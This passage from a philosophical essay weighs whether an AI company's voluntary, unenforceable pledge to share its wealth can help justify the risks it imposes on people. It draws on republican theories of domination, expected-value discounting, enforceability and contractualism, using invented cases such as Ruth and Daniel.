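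Chiara Cordelli's objection is closer to Paine's. In *Reparative Justice and the Moral Limits of Discretionary Philanthropy* (2016), she argues that where wealth is unjustly distributed, rich people owe much of what they give away. They should therefore think of giving it as repaying a debt, which does not allow them to pick whichever recipient or cause they find most appealing. If Cordelli is right, donors often have discretion they should not have, whether or not the recipients could manage without the money.

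Philanthropy also has defenders. Rob Reich, who is critical of much of it, argues in *Just Giving* (2018) that foundations can be useful because they answer to neither voters nor customers. They can pay for long, uncertain experiments that politicians and businesses would avoid, and governments can later take over whatever works. Beth Breeze, in *In Defence of Philanthropy* (2021), worries that sweeping criticism will discourage giving.

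Reich's argument is a good reason to let a foundation spend twenty years on an unpromising vaccine, but a much weaker reason to let a company decide each year whether the translator can pay her rent. A foundation can abandon a failed experiment, but she will need somewhere to live whether or not the programme succeeds. Breeze's worry is also reasonable, and republicans can accept it, because they can object to a donor's power over people without wanting the donor to keep the money. As O'Shea says of healthcare, republicans need not accept unlimited harm to people's health to avoid dependence.

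### Four ways of giving

Suppose first that an AI company sends $5,000 to every household in a town, without warning and only once. Nobody has planned around the money, and the company cannot threaten to withhold it after it arrives. The residents may hope for more and speak well of the company for a while, but like the aunt in the earlier example, the company does not dominate anyone through the gift.

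Now suppose the company irrevocably transfers shares to a trust it does not control. The trustees must divide the income equally among the residents. After ten years, some residents could not live in the town without it. The company does not dominate them through this dependence, because it no longer has any discretion over the money. If the trustees could pay whomever they liked, the residents would have reason to fear the trustees.

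A grant is harder to classify if the company decides each December whether to renew it. In its first year, a grant of $12,000 for each adult is much like an unexpected gift. By the sixth year, one resident has given up a second job to look after her father, while a dentist still spends the money on holidays. The company now dominates the carer but not the dentist, particularly if it can stop paying her while still paying everyone else. This is so even though the amount and terms have not changed since the first year, and the company may never have thought about the carer.

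Finally, suppose that the company's software has put most of the town out of work, and the company has pledged to share its profits with the people who lost their jobs but has not yet paid anything. On Lovett's account, it dominates those who have no other prospect of a decent income, provided that the pledge has created a relationship on which they depend. Pettit's position is less clear. They do not yet have an income that the company could take away, and he says in his note that a wish for patronage is irrelevant. But these people have to rely on patronage for food and rent, and his remark about philanthropic offers suggests that he would distinguish this from a mere wish. If the company also owes them compensation, withholding it would be interference. The better view is that the company dominates them. It would not if they had adequate public support or could find other work, though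 it might still owe them something.

Pettit distinguishes being under someone's power from facing the possibility that someone will acquire power over you. People who have jobs now but fear that AI will replace them in five years are in the second situation. The possibility deserves worry in proportion to its likelihood, but it is not yet domination. So a company that pledges to look after people in a future without work does not dominate them through that pledge today, unless they already depend on it.

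### When the objection applies to a pledge

The republican objection applies to a benefit pledge only if the company can decide, without any effective outside check, whether the recipients get the money. The recipients must also need the money and have no adequate substitute, and the company's discretion must give it power over their important choices, such as whether to criticise it in public. That power is easiest to see where recipients already live on the company's payments, or where the company owes them the money and can single out individuals. If the company owes the money, withholding it can count as interference, but the company still has little control over someone who can manage without it.

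The invented pledge meets the condition about discretion, since the company could drop it at any time or refuse to pay its critics. For most people exposed to the danger, it does not meet the condition about need, because they would like $50,000 but can live without it. The company therefore does not dominate them through the money, though it may do so through the danger. The same pledge may let the company dominate a woman who is about to lose her home and has no other hope of keeping it.

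## How to discount a pledge by its chance of being kept

Even if the hypothetical company does not dominate someone through its $50,000 pledge, that person still has to judge how far the pledge makes up for the danger. On the discounting view, that depends on how likely the company is to pay.

Suppose one of them could sell her place in the queue to receive the $50,000. She would be foolish to sell it for $1, and a buyer would be foolish to pay the full amount. An uncertain benefit is worth something, though less than a certain one, and the natural way to value it is to multiply the amount by its probability. The legal scholars Goetz and Scott (1980) add in *Enforcing Promises* that someone who has been promised money mainly cares whether it comes, not whether the other party pays voluntarily or from fear of a court.

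English judges already value benefits that depended on someone else's choice. In *Perry v Raleys Solicitors* (2019), a man sued the solicitors who had advised him badly about a claim. The UK Supreme Court held that such a claimant must prove what he himself would have done, but that judges should value the chance that other people would have acted in his favour. According to Gatehouse Law's summary of the judgment, one reason is that it would be absurd to award nothing to a claimant with a 49% chance of success and full damages to one with a 51% chance.

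A discounter finds the entitlement-only view similarly absurd, because it gives no weight to an unsecured pledge with a 99% chance of being kept but counts a secured benefit that is no more likely to arrive. The legal comparison is limited, since the judge values the chance in order to compensate someone who lost it, whereas the company wants to use the chance to justify endangering people. But the comparison shows that a benefit can have value even when it depends on another party's free decision.

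### The calculation

The method has five steps.

1. Estimate the size of the benefit, allowing for any delay before people receive it.
2. Estimate the chance that the company will be able to pay.
3. Estimate the chance that it will pay if it is able to.
4. Work out what share of the money would reach the exposed.
5. Work out the expected harm to the exposed, and compare it with the product of the first four figures.

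In the invented example, the expected harm is $10,000 for each person and the whole $50,000 goes to the people exposed to the risk, so the pledge breaks even when the overall chance of payment is 0.2. That would be the case, for instance, if the company had a 0.5 chance of being able to pay and a 0.4 chance of paying if able.

If the overall chance is only 0.1, the pledge is worth $5,000 and covers half of the expected harm. If the chance is 0.3, the pledge is worth $15,000, which exceeds the expected harm by $5,000 per person. Reaching a verdict only requires knowing whether the chance is above or below 0.2.

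Delay can change whether a pledge offsets the harm. If the danger is immediate but the company would pay in ten years, $50,000 is worth about $30,700 today at a discount rate of 5% a year. The break-even chance of payment rises to about 0.33, so a 0.3 chance is no longer enough.

A pledge that passes the test doesn't excuse the company from taking precautions. If the company could halve the danger by spending $100 per person, it would reduce each person's expected loss by $5,000, and the prospect of $50,000 later doesn't justify failing to do so.

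O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, made a similar calculation from the company's side. They imagined a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion in 2060, which under their proposal would have to give away about $488 billion a year. After discounting for the wait until 2060 and the 99% chance of owing nothing, they put the expected cost today at about $649 million, or about eight cents for each of eight billion people. They assumed a legally binding commitment that the company would honour, so a pledge that nobody could enforce would be worth less.

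### Estimating whether the company will pay

No AI company has ever had to hand out a fortune it had promised, so any estimate of how willing one would be has to start from other kinds of promises.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no tests drawn from commitments they made in 2023 and 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies scored zero on a test whenever the researchers found no adequate published evidence, so some may have kept promises without saying so. The evidence stops at the end of 2024.

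Billionaires who sign the Giving Pledge promise to give at least half of their wealth to charity, during their lives or at death. According to the Institute for Policy Studies' *New Report “Giving Pledge at 15” by the Charity Reform Initiative* (2025), 8 of the 22 signers who had died (36%) had kept that promise. The institute campaigns for higher taxes on wealth, and 22 people is a small sample, but once signers have died, we can tell whether they kept the promise.

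Lu (2025) examined 1,041 firms with targets for cutting carbon emissions by 2020. Of these, 9% failed and another 31% had targets that disappeared, so at most about 61% succeeded. Announcing a target brought a firm better press and better environmental scores. Missing it brought no significant stock market reaction, and the media covered only three of the 88 failures. Companies often gain more from making a promise than they lose by breaking it.

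Given these records, 0.4 looks like a fair first guess for the invented company. But if a million people are exposed, keeping the pledge would cost $50 billion, far more than publishing a safety report. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that firms give up little expected revenue by promising to share enormous profits, because such profits are unlikely. A firm's willingness to sign is therefore weak evidence that it would pay, and a cautious estimate would be lower than 0.4.

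### When the company no longer needs approval

The third step depends on how willing the company will be to keep its pledge once it is rich enough to pay everyone $50,000, which is easy to confuse with how willing it seems now. By then it may need customers, staff and the tolerance of governments much less than it does today.

Suppose the company has an even chance of becoming rich enough to pay. If it does, there is only a 0.2 chance that it will pay. If it doesn't, it will certainly want to keep its word, because it will still depend on public goodwill, but it won't have the money. The chance of payment is therefore 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1, and the pledge is worth only $5,000. Someone who instead multiplies the 0.5 chance of being able to pay by the company's average willingness across both futures, 0.6, gets 0.3 and wrongly concludes that the pledge covers the harm.

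There are reasons to expect such a gap. Huang and Manning argue in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* that by the time redistribution becomes urgent, the owners of AI may be powerful enough to escape taxes and other people too weak to demand a share. Acemoglu and Robinson describe a similar problem in the history of democracy in *Theory of Political Transitions*. Elites who feared revolution made concessions to the poor, but the threat was often temporary, so redistribution in one year did not guarantee that it would continue.

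Wealth could also make a company more willing to keep its pledge. A firm earning a trillion dollars a year could easily pay $50 billion. The Giving Pledge offers some evidence, though it is hard to interpret. Thirty-two of the original American signers are still billionaires, and together they are 283% richer than when they signed. Their giving has not kept pace with their fortunes, but they can still keep the promise in their wills. Whether wealth makes a company more or less willing to pay, the estimate has to be about the company as it would be when payment is due.

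### Who gains and who bears the risk

The average benefit from AI may be large even if many people receive nothing. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, consider AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people can. Without redistribution, they expect a narrow group, such as the owners of AI labs and data centres, to capture most of the gains. They add that the profits may leave the country if foreigners own the AI.

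The same thing can happen with a pledge. Suppose the invented company changes its plan and promises $100,000 to half of the exposed people and nothing to the rest. The average promise is still $50,000, and at a 0.3 chance of payment, the exposed are still $5,000 ahead on average. But half of them have an expected benefit of $30,000, while the rest face the same danger with no expected benefit. Endörfer discusses a similar case, in which an Amish farmer who never flies lives under a flight path and may lose an arm to falling debris.

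Someone discounting a pledge can deal with this by doing the calculation separately for each group. The results show who gains and who loses, but not whether it is fair to endanger one group to benefit another.

An average taken in dollars can also mislead, because the same sum does more good for a poor person than for a rich one. If doubling someone's wealth does her equal good whatever she starts with, then $50,000 does more than eleven times as much good for a person with $25,000 as for a person with $500,000.

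The $10 million value for a death needs similar care, because poor people tend to accept less extra pay for dangerous work. If the company used $2 million in a poor district, the expected harm there would fall to $2,000 and a pledge with a 0.04 chance of payment would break even. Putting the most dangerous activities wherever people were poorest would then look sensible. Using one figure for everybody avoids this, and so does giving more weight to losses that fall on the poor.

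### The company's own estimate

Research on individuals suggests that a company may not be the best judge of whether it will pay, even though it knows more about its plans than anyone else does. *The paradox of knowing* (Dunning, 2013) describes an experiment in which 83% of students predicted that they would buy a daffodil for charity. The students expected only 56% of their peers to buy one, and 43% did.

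*Feeling "holier than thou"* (Epley and Dunning, 2000) reports several studies in which people overestimated their own generosity but judged other people's much more accurately. They were also unwilling to use base rates (how often people in general do something) to predict their own behaviour. Dunning thinks people see that circumstances constrain others but believe their own intentions will be enough to make them act.

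A board deciding whether to give up $50 billion is in a very different position from students buying daffodils, but directors can make the same mistake if they sincerely mean to pay and give little thought to the pressure they will face from investors and competitors in ten years. A company also has a commercial reason to sound reliable. It makes sense to have outsiders who know the company estimate the chance that it will keep its pledge, starting from the record of similar promises.

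### What better estimates cannot fix

A discounter can accept all of these criticisms and calculate again. Other objections would remain even if every figure were right.

Endörfer uses the farmer under the flight path to raise a problem for expected-value calculations. Suppose each person living there has a one in a million chance of an injury that $500,000 would fully compensate. The airlines could pay $500,000 to anyone who is injured, or 50 cents to everyone in advance. Both schemes have the same expected value, so the calculation gives no reason to prefer either. Yet it would be callous to tell a man who has lost an arm that the 50 cents had already compensated him.

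Endörfer criticizes a particular moral theory that judges risks by people's prospects beforehand, but the discounting method does too. Even if the invented company keeps its word, it pays $50,000 to each survivor and the same amount to the family of the one person in a thousand who dies, a loss valued at $10 million.

One reply is that most people dislike risk and would rather have the insurance than the 50 cents. Another is that they would fear ending up injured and uncompensated. Endörfer answers that a larger payment in advance could outweigh both. He suggests that an ordinarily cautious person would at some point give up the $500,000 for a guaranteed payment of, say, $10,000. This case is less troubling, since $10,000 is a very good price for a one in a million risk, but the injured man is still left far short of what he has lost. A discounter could say instead that expected value determines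 whether a benefit helps to justify a risk, and that the company may owe the victims more afterwards.

This objection would apply just as well if an independent trust held the 50 cents. The republican complaint, by contrast, is about who controls the money, no matter how likely payment is.

### Why a discounter may want the pledge to be enforceable

Someone who discounts pledges can still prefer a contract, because the threat of a lawsuit makes payment more likely. Suppose enforceable terms would raise the chance that the invented company pays, if it is able to, from 0.4 to 0.9. The chance that it is able to pay stays at 0.5, because a court cannot make a company pay money it does not have. The overall chance of payment rises from 0.2 to 0.45, and the value of the promise rises from $10,000 to $22,500. An enforceable promise of about $22,000 would be worth as much as the original $50,000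 pledge.

Reliability also helps people plan. Goetz and Scott imagine someone with $100 to divide between the present and the future, who hears that she will receive another $50 later. She now spends $75 instead of $50. If the money comes, she has split the total evenly. If it doesn't, she has only $25 left and is worse off than if she had never heard the promise. If a broken pledge disrupted people's plans and cost each exposed person $5,000, the break-even chance in the invented example would rise from 0.2 to about 0.27. People can protect themselves by not counting on the money, but then they lose the advantage of knowing about it early.

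The company may gain from binding itself too. Richard Posner's *Gratuitous promises in economics and law* (1982) gives the example of a builder who runs into unexpected difficulties and may go bankrupt. The buyer of the house offers to pay more than the agreed price, but if she is free to go back on the offer, the builder may abandon the job anyway. An AI company that wants the public to put up with its risks could be in the buyer's position.

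Legal terms work only if someone can enforce them against the company when the pledge comes due. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that firms would find loopholes, use clever accounting or simply flout the clause. Acemoglu (2002), in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, explains that rulers cannot bind themselves by contract, because the state enforces contracts and they control the state. Concern for reputation is only a partial substitute for enforcement. An AI company is not a government, but one that grew powerful enough to get the law changed would have a similar problem. The 0.9 may therefore be too high, especially in futures where the company is rich.

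Enforcement can also make companies promise less. Goetz and Scott point out that people who expect to be held to their promises make fewer of them and attach more conditions. Suppose the invented company would bind itself to pay only $20,000. With a 0.45 chance of payment, that promise is worth $9,000. The unenforceable pledge of $50,000 has a 0.2 chance of payment, so it is worth $10,000. Someone who compared only these discounted values would choose the unenforceable pledge, even though the company can drop it whenever it likes.

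## Whether a very reliable benefactor is enough

Comparing a binding promise of $20,000 with a $50,000 pledge that the company can drop makes it hard to tell what enforceability is worth, because the sums and the chances of payment both differ. A fairer comparison would give both the same sum and the same chance of payment.

Ruth and Daniel each expect $50,000 next January, and each will lose their house without it. Ruth has a contract with a company, and a court would make the company pay even if it didn't want to. Her only risk is a 5% chance that the company goes bankrupt and leaves nothing for her to claim. Daniel has a friendly letter from another company. That company is certain to have the money, but there is a 5% chance that it will lose interest in him. Each has a 95% chance of keeping their house and an expected payment of $47,500.

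On the discounting view, Ruth and Daniel are equally well off. Most people would probably still rather be Ruth, but some of them may not believe that Daniel's chance is really 95%. Kindness is harder to predict than solvency, and the record of voluntary promises would not support an estimate anywhere near 95%. That is a good reason to doubt real pledges, but it does not help us decide whether Ruth has anything Daniel lacks if the figures are right.

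### Freedom and the odds of interference

The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer would say that Daniel's position is bad only to the extent that it makes things likely to go wrong for him. They define freedom as the absence of interference and think republicans have misunderstood what is wrong with a master's power. In a passage Goldwater quotes, Carter argues that dominated people are less free, even if nobody interferes with them, because interference is more probable than it would otherwise be. He is describing how power usually works, so there could be exceptions.

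Boccacci (2023), in *Domination and Freedom*, explains that this measure of freedom covers the combinations of actions a person can perform, and weights future ones by the probability that nobody will interfere. Combinations matter because a highwayman who demands your money or your life leaves you able to keep either, but not both. Kramer makes a similar point about a slave with a kind master. The slave may be able to answer back, and he may be able to avoid a beating, but if he cannot do both, the master has reduced his freedom without touching him.

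Robert Goodin and Frank Jackson's "Freedom from Fear" also defines freedom by probabilities. They imagine wanting to paint their house white in a city that forbids it. The law affects their freedom long before a constable knocks on the door, so actual interference cannot be all that matters. But they think it would be premature to fear the mere possibility of a constable, since the chance may be tiny. They conclude that freedom is "the absence of any probable external impediments to action".

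Goldwater thinks they concede too much by treating the knock on the door as the first actual interference. A prisoner who sits still all day is no freer than one who pushes against the walls, because the walls restrict both all the time. In the same way, the law already interferes with everyone who might want a white house. This argument would help Daniel if his company had a known practice of cutting off its critics, because the practice would already restrict what he could say. But if the company merely could adopt such a practice, nothing yet restricts him the way the walls restrict the prisoner.

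Kramer tests the republican view with a Gentle Giant, who is strong and clever enough to subjugate her whole village but loathes the idea of interfering with anyone and goes to live in distant hills. The chance that she will trouble the villagers is practically zero, and Kramer finds it implausible that she makes them unfree. Boccacci also quotes an example from Boudewijn de Bruin. Sue can reach her flat only by lift, and Tania stands in front of the button but always steps aside when Sue approaches. Tania could easily stop her, and no law forbids it, yet Sue gets home exactly as she would if Tania did not exist.

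The giant is the better example for Kramer, partly because she has gone away. Sue has to get past Tania every evening and might think it wise to smile at her. Daniel is more like Sue than like the villagers, because he can't ignore the company until it has paid him and so has to stay on good terms with it.

Measuring freedom by probabilities, as Carter and Kramer do, also implies that a person may be freer as a slave than she would be if her master freed her. Michael Harbour describes a slave whose master seldom asks her to do anything and gives her plenty of resources. She has no working skills, and if he freed her, she would be destitute and face continual interference. Boccacci thinks liberals have to accept that such cases are possible, and that they should add something to their theory to explain what is still wrong with her position.

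### Freedom through flattery

Pettit set out his main answer in a 2011 article about Isaiah Berlin, who defended freedom as non-interference. Berlin had criticised the view, which Pettit attributes to Thomas Hobbes, that people are free if nothing stops them from doing what they want. On that view, a prisoner could free himself by learning to like prison, which Berlin thought was absurd. He compared options to doors and said that for a person to be free, all of them must be open, including those the person has no wish to go through.

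Pettit agrees, but adds a doorkeeper who can shut any door. If open doors were enough for freedom, people could free themselves by winning the doorkeeper over. Pettit thinks this is as absurd as the prisoner's method. People cannot make themselves free, he writes, "by cozying up to the powerful and keeping them sweet". Someone who agrees with Berlin that the contented prisoner is still unfree should therefore say the same of the successful flatterer, because the doorkeeper can still shut the doors.

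This is awkward for Goodin and Jackson too, because successful flattery makes interference less likely. Kramer's partial reply is that a slave who has to flatter his master cannot both speak his mind and avoid punishment, so flattery does not restore all the freedom the master's power took away. But suppose the master is so fond of the slave that he would forgive him anything. The slave then no longer has to avoid any combination of actions, and Kramer would have to count him as nearly as free as someone with no master. Pettit would say that the slave still acts only with his master's permission.

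The same thing can happen with a pledge. Suppose Daniel's company was only 60% likely to pay him. He had planned to speak against its new data centre at a public hearing, but he stayed at home and wrote a grateful letter to the local newspaper instead. This raised the chance of payment to 95%. Someone discounting the pledge would raise its value from $30,000 to $47,500 and record an improvement of $17,500. Daniel is now more likely to keep his house. But the new figure would be the same if he had spoken at the hearing and the company had become more reliable for reasons unrelated to him.

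A careful discounter can avoid this mistake by estimating Daniel's chance as 95% if he keeps quiet and 60% if he speaks. Speaking would therefore cost him $17,500 in expected value. Ruth's chance is 95% either way, so speaking would cost her nothing. An estimate based only on what people are likely to do hides this difference between them, especially if nearly everyone has already decided to keep quiet.

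However, Pettit's argument is about what freedom is, and someone can discount a pledge without having a theory of freedom. She can agree that flattery did not make Daniel freer and still say, correctly, that it improved his finances. The argument is a problem for her only if she also claims that the discounted value covers everything that matters about the pledge.

### Why robustness is different from probability

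Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, deny that republicans ignore probability. They accept that no protection is total, but they want people to be as safe as possible whatever the powerful party wants, even if it wants to harm them. On their view, how safe people should be in that case does not depend on how likely it is.

Suppose Ruth, like Daniel, faces a 5% chance that her company will turn against her. Nadia faces the same chance with a third company. She has a contract too, but she would have to sue in a distant court at her own expense.

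| | Chance of payment if the company is friendly | Chance of payment if it turns hostile | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Nadia | 97% | 57% | 95% |
| Daniel | 100% | 0% | 95% |

A discounter gives the hostile case a weight of only 5%, because it is unlikely. Republicans look at that case separately, and in it Ruth is much better protected than Nadia, and Nadia much better than Daniel. Critics who call robustness an obscure way of talking about probability are partly right, because robustness does consist of probabilities. But republicans refuse to average the probability that matters most to them, the one for the hostile case, with the others.

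One good reason to refuse is that Daniel's own behaviour may affect whether the company turns hostile. If he has to be careful what he says to keep the chance at 5%, the figure is low partly because the company has power over him.

But suppose the company would never hold anything against him, and the 5% is just the chance that its directors get bored with the scheme. Flattery would then be useless, and he could criticise the company as freely as Ruth could. He has some reason to fear losing his house, but so does she. Since he has no reason to defer to the company, it is hard to see why he would fail Pettit's eyeball test. A republican can reply that his fear, unlike Ruth's, comes from someone's power over him. That is true, but his position now looks much less like a slave's.

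### Simpson's impossibility objection

Ruth also depends on what other people decide. She will get the money through the courts only if the judge applies the law, officials carry out the order and nobody powerful enough to stop them tries to. Simpson (2017) argues in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that all security depends on other people in this way, and that nobody can therefore be free in Pettit's sense.

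Simpson imagines three masters and a slave. No master can overpower the slave alone, but any two can together. If one master wants to attack and the other two refuse, the slave clearly depends on the goodwill of those two. If all three are kind, two would have to change their minds before anyone could hurt him. But Simpson thinks the slave still depends on their goodwill, and the slave would still be wise to keep them happy.

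Simpson also describes a Dalit, a member of the group once called "untouchable", who draws water from a village well shared with the upper castes. Within living memory, people lynched Dalits for doing this. Suppose the villagers have sincerely rejected the caste system, and the man now draws his water without fear. Only their moral convictions protect him from attack, and on Pettit's theory a powerful party's convictions do not make anyone free. Outside protectors would not solve the problem, because they could join an attack too. Kings and generals are equally exposed, since enough people acting together could overpower anyone.

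One reply is that the man is not subject to anybody's will, because no single villager could overpower him. Niko Kolodny suggested, without endorsing it, a test that republicans could use to support this reply. The test is to imagine that one party wants to interfere with someone, keep everyone else's intentions the same, and see whether the interference happens. The results differ for Ruth and Daniel, because the judge would order Ruth's company to pay her even if it wanted to keep the money, while Daniel would get nothing if his company wanted to keep his.

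Simpson objects that the test misses powers people have only as a group. Holidaymakers on a beach may be able to save a drowning swimmer by forming a chain, although none of them could do it alone. It would be wrong to say they cannot save him merely because they have not yet linked arms.

Pettit needs to recognise powers of this kind. He thinks citizens can avoid domination by the state because they could resist it together if it abused its position, although no citizen could do so alone. But Simpson argues that if citizens together can overpower the state, they can also overpower any one citizen, and that if they cannot, the state dominates them all. Sharing power equally within the group does not help, because a gang may give each member an equal vote and still attack one of them.

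Lovett and Pettit reply that a group does not have a power merely because its members could acquire it. They imagine a woman who jogs through a park near her home every evening. Any two of her neighbours could together overpower her, and two of them would like to attack her. But they cannot do it unless each knows that the other is willing and both know of a way to do it, such as a place to meet. In a healthy society, even asking a neighbour whether he was interested would be risky. The jogger therefore does not need to flatter every pair of her neighbours.

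They contrast her with a black customer entering a café in the American South in the early twentieth century. The white customers all know that if one of them tells him to leave and he refuses, the others will help throw him out. Because they could do this without further planning, they dominate him even if they let him drink his coffee in peace.

Lovett and Pettit argue that resisting a government is different from attacking a random person. In a robust democracy, everyone may know that many others would support a protest against an unconstitutional government, and civic groups may be ready to organise it. Those same people would probably oppose someone who tried to raise a mob against an ordinary citizen. Pettit still gave this answer in 2024, although Simpson had published a rejoinder, *Freedom and Trust*, in 2019.

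The reply refutes the claim that everyone is always at the mercy of any group that could overpower them. It also helps explain why Ruth's contract protects her. To cheat her, the company would have to find out whether the judge was willing to help, and its lawyers could go to prison for asking. If everyone in town knew that the judge did whatever the company wanted, the contract might protect her little better than Daniel's letter protects him.

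But this reply makes it harder to use the need for flattery as evidence of domination, as Pettit did against Berlin. Lovett and Pettit accept that the three masters may have no plan today and yet be able to make one very easily if the slave defies them. He would then have good reason to fear and flatter them. Lovett and Pettit nevertheless say that the masters do not dominate him yet, because what he has to fear is the probability that they will acquire the power. Their reply also makes probability an important part of explaining what is wrong with the slave's situation.

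The jogger's safety also depends partly on her neighbours' decency, since a man looking for an accomplice takes a risk only if most people would refuse and report him. Simpson concludes from his own argument that people's freedom always depends on some civic virtue in others. He points out that readers in stable, prosperous countries easily forget how quickly crowds can form, and he calls it a triumph of governance when mob violence is unlikely. Lovett and Pettit agree with him about that, but they credit the barriers that good government puts in attackers' way.

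Security against other people is therefore a matter of degree, which depends on how many of them would have to turn against you and how easily they could organise. It differs from the overall chance of payment, which is 95% for both Ruth and Daniel. Daniel's company could decide on its own not to pay him, whereas Ruth's company would also need the cooperation of a court and of anyone who might overturn the court's decision. Ruth is therefore much more secure than Daniel against a company that changes its mind, though no arrangement could make her completely secure.

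### Kolodny's criticism

In "Being Under the Power of Others", Kolodny disputes Pettit's claim that citizens can control the state. If being under someone's power is bad in itself, using the state to restrain a company only puts people under a greater power. As Simpson reports, Kolodny also argues that a tiny share in a collective decision doesn't give anyone control of it, even if all the shares are equal. If he is right, Ruth has no more control over the state that runs the court than Daniel has over his company.

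Kolodny's own theory, which is about subordination, may leave more room for a reliable benefactor. According to Lovett and Pettit, Kolodny thinks powerful people avoid subordinating others if they are "resolutely disposed to refrain" from interfering. They reply that self-restraint, however virtuous, does not remove domination. If Kolodny is right, a benefactor who would never use its power against Daniel may not wrong him by having it. But a company is a poor candidate for such trust, because its owners can replace directors who have that disposition.

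Kolodny's point about voting is persuasive, but Ruth does not need to control the state to have an advantage over Daniel. She can decide whether to sue, and if she does, the court has to deal with her claim whether or not anyone feels generous towards her. Daniel cannot start any process that would oblige his company to answer him.

### What remains of the republican claim

Several of the republican points are about risk, and discounters should accept them. Their estimates should show whether the chance of payment depends on the recipient's silence and what happens if the company turns hostile. The claim that Daniel is less free than Ruth is harder to establish. Simpson worries that this debate may come down to emphasis, with republicans stressing that someone could interfere and their opponents stressing that she won't.

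Pettit usually starts from what makes someone a free person, but *The freedom of choice and persons in republican theory* (2025) argues that for most purposes other than rhetoric it is better to talk about freedom of choice. Doing so helps here because republicans then have to say which choice is unfree. If the company might punish Daniel for speaking at the hearing, they can say that he is unfree to speak. If it would never do so, they have to say that he is unfree in some more general way, which Carter and Kramer have little reason to accept.

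As a compromise, Boccacci argues that domination can make a person's freedom less valuable even when it does not reduce the amount she has. This would explain what is wrong with the position of Harbour's slave without denying that she can do more than she could if her master freed her. Daniel might likewise have as much freedom as Ruth, but his would be worth less because it depends on the company's favour. Someone could accept this and still measure the amount of freedom as Carter and Kramer do.

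The most secure republican claim is about standing, which means being in a position to demand something from someone else. If January passes without a payment, Ruth can tell her company that it owes her $50,000 and must pay by Friday. Daniel can remind his company of its letter and say how much he needs the money, but he is asking for a favour. This would be true even if both messages were equally likely to work, and even if Daniel's company were so good-natured that he never had to watch what he said.

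Ruth can have standing without controlling the state or being safe from every possible conspiracy, so Simpson's and Kolodny's objections don't defeat it. Her standing would do her little good if no court would ever hear her, but her right to demand the money is still different from her chance of getting it. Whether the lack of such standing weakens the case for exposing people to a risk is a separate question.

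It is hard to say how much standing is worth. One could ask how much of the $50,000 Daniel would give up to exchange his letter for a contract like Ruth's, with the chance of payment still at 95%. If he would give up $5,000, the discounted value leaves out something that matters to him. If he would give up nothing, that may be because he has lived on favours for so long that he no longer minds asking for them, in which case his answer is poor evidence of what standing is worth.

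## Whether an unsecured benefit can help justify a risk

Suppose Daniel's company also runs an AI system that raises his chance of dying by 1 in 1,000. When he asks why he should accept that risk, the company reminds him that it intends to pay him $50,000. On the entitlement-only view, the intended payment does nothing to justify the risk, however likely the company is to pay, because Daniel has no right to the money.

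The argument for this view has five premises.

1. The company endangers people without their agreement, so it must be able to justify doing so.
2. It alone decides whether they receive the money it has pledged.
3. People who need the money therefore depend on the company's goodwill.
4. Depending on another party's goodwill for something you need is objectionable.
5. A benefit that people can get only through objectionable dependence does not count towards justifying a risk to them.

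If all five premises are true, the pledge does not help justify the risk to people who need the money. Few would reject the first premise, and the second is true of any pledge the company is free to drop. The third and fourth apply only to people who need the money, so the argument does not cover, for example, a dentist who would spend it on holidays.

The fifth premise is the weak one. A prisoner with diabetes might get insulin only because her guard chooses to bring it, as he has every day so far. She ought to have it by right. But the insulin keeps her alive, and an account of how she fares in prison would be wrong if it left that out. Her dependence on the guard is a reason to change how she gets the insulin, but it doesn't make the insulin worthless.

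### Why a real benefit might still not count

A defender can reply that the company may be unable to cite the money in its own defence, even if the money is well worth having. Some real benefits don't count towards justifying a risk. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, imagines someone who picks a revolver at random from 100,000, only one of which holds a bullet, and fires it at a sleeping man's head. The chance of death is less than 1 in 500,000. Smith thinks the player's enjoyment could never justify this, however great it was, and nor could a slice of toast offered as a reward.

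But they go to the player, while the $50,000 would go to the person in danger. The entitlement-only view needs another reason to exclude the $50,000. The best candidate is a premise, missing from the argument above, that a company that endangers people without their agreement owes the justification to them, and that a benefit can be part of that justification only if they can hold the company to providing it.

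Smith discusses a case from the philosopher David McCarthy that helps to support this. A man suddenly falls ill and will die without a drug that his neighbour has stockpiled. There is no time to ask her, so he takes what he needs. Most people think this is permissible, even though the drug is hers. After he recovers, he tells her that he will probably replace it because he is generous, but that he doesn't owe her anything. She would be right to be angry, even if she was sure he would replace it, because he owes her a replacement and is treating it as a gift.

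A company that says "we may choose to repay you" seems to be doing the same. It asks people to bear the danger now and leaves itself free to decide later whether they get anything for it. If it then keeps the money, they can call it ungenerous, but they can't say it broke the terms on which it endangered them, because it never accepted any. This applies to the dentist too, whether or not she needs the money, because she has no claim to it.

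This is a good argument about debts, but what justified taking the drug was the man's need, and the likely replacement can matter too. Suppose two neighbours had stockpiles, and he knew that he would very probably repay one and never repay the other. He would have a reason to take the drug from the first, although neither could force him to pay. So the chance of an unsecured repayment can help to justify taking the drug, even though it does not settle what he owes. In the same way, a pledge can be a reason to let a company go ahead without being the compensation it owes the people it endangers.

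### What contractualists say about compensation

The idea that people who endanger others owe them a justification is central to contractualism, a moral theory developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. On this theory, an action is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People can object to a principle only on their own behalf, and the strongest single objection generally wins. So it is wrong to kill one man to spare ten million people a slight discomfort, because none of the ten million has an objection as strong as his.

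Contractualists who write about risk use language that seems to support the entitlement-only view. Rahul Kumar thinks a principle permitting air travel should give anyone it injures "a claim to compensation". In *Just Social Risk Imposition and the Demand for Fair Risk Sharing* (2022), Yunmeng Cai treats many common risks as by-products of a society's choice of institutions and wants a guarantee that victims will be compensated. If airlines can afford to compensate people under the flight paths, those people can reasonably reject a principle that permits the flights without offering them any compensation.

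It is less clear that contractualism requires enforceable benefits. According to Endörfer, contractualists disagree about when to compare people's objections. Some compare them before anyone knows who will be hurt, when each person has only a small chance of injury. For them, compensation matters because it improves a person's prospects, and a pledge that is 95% likely to be kept does that as well as a contract that is 95% likely to pay.

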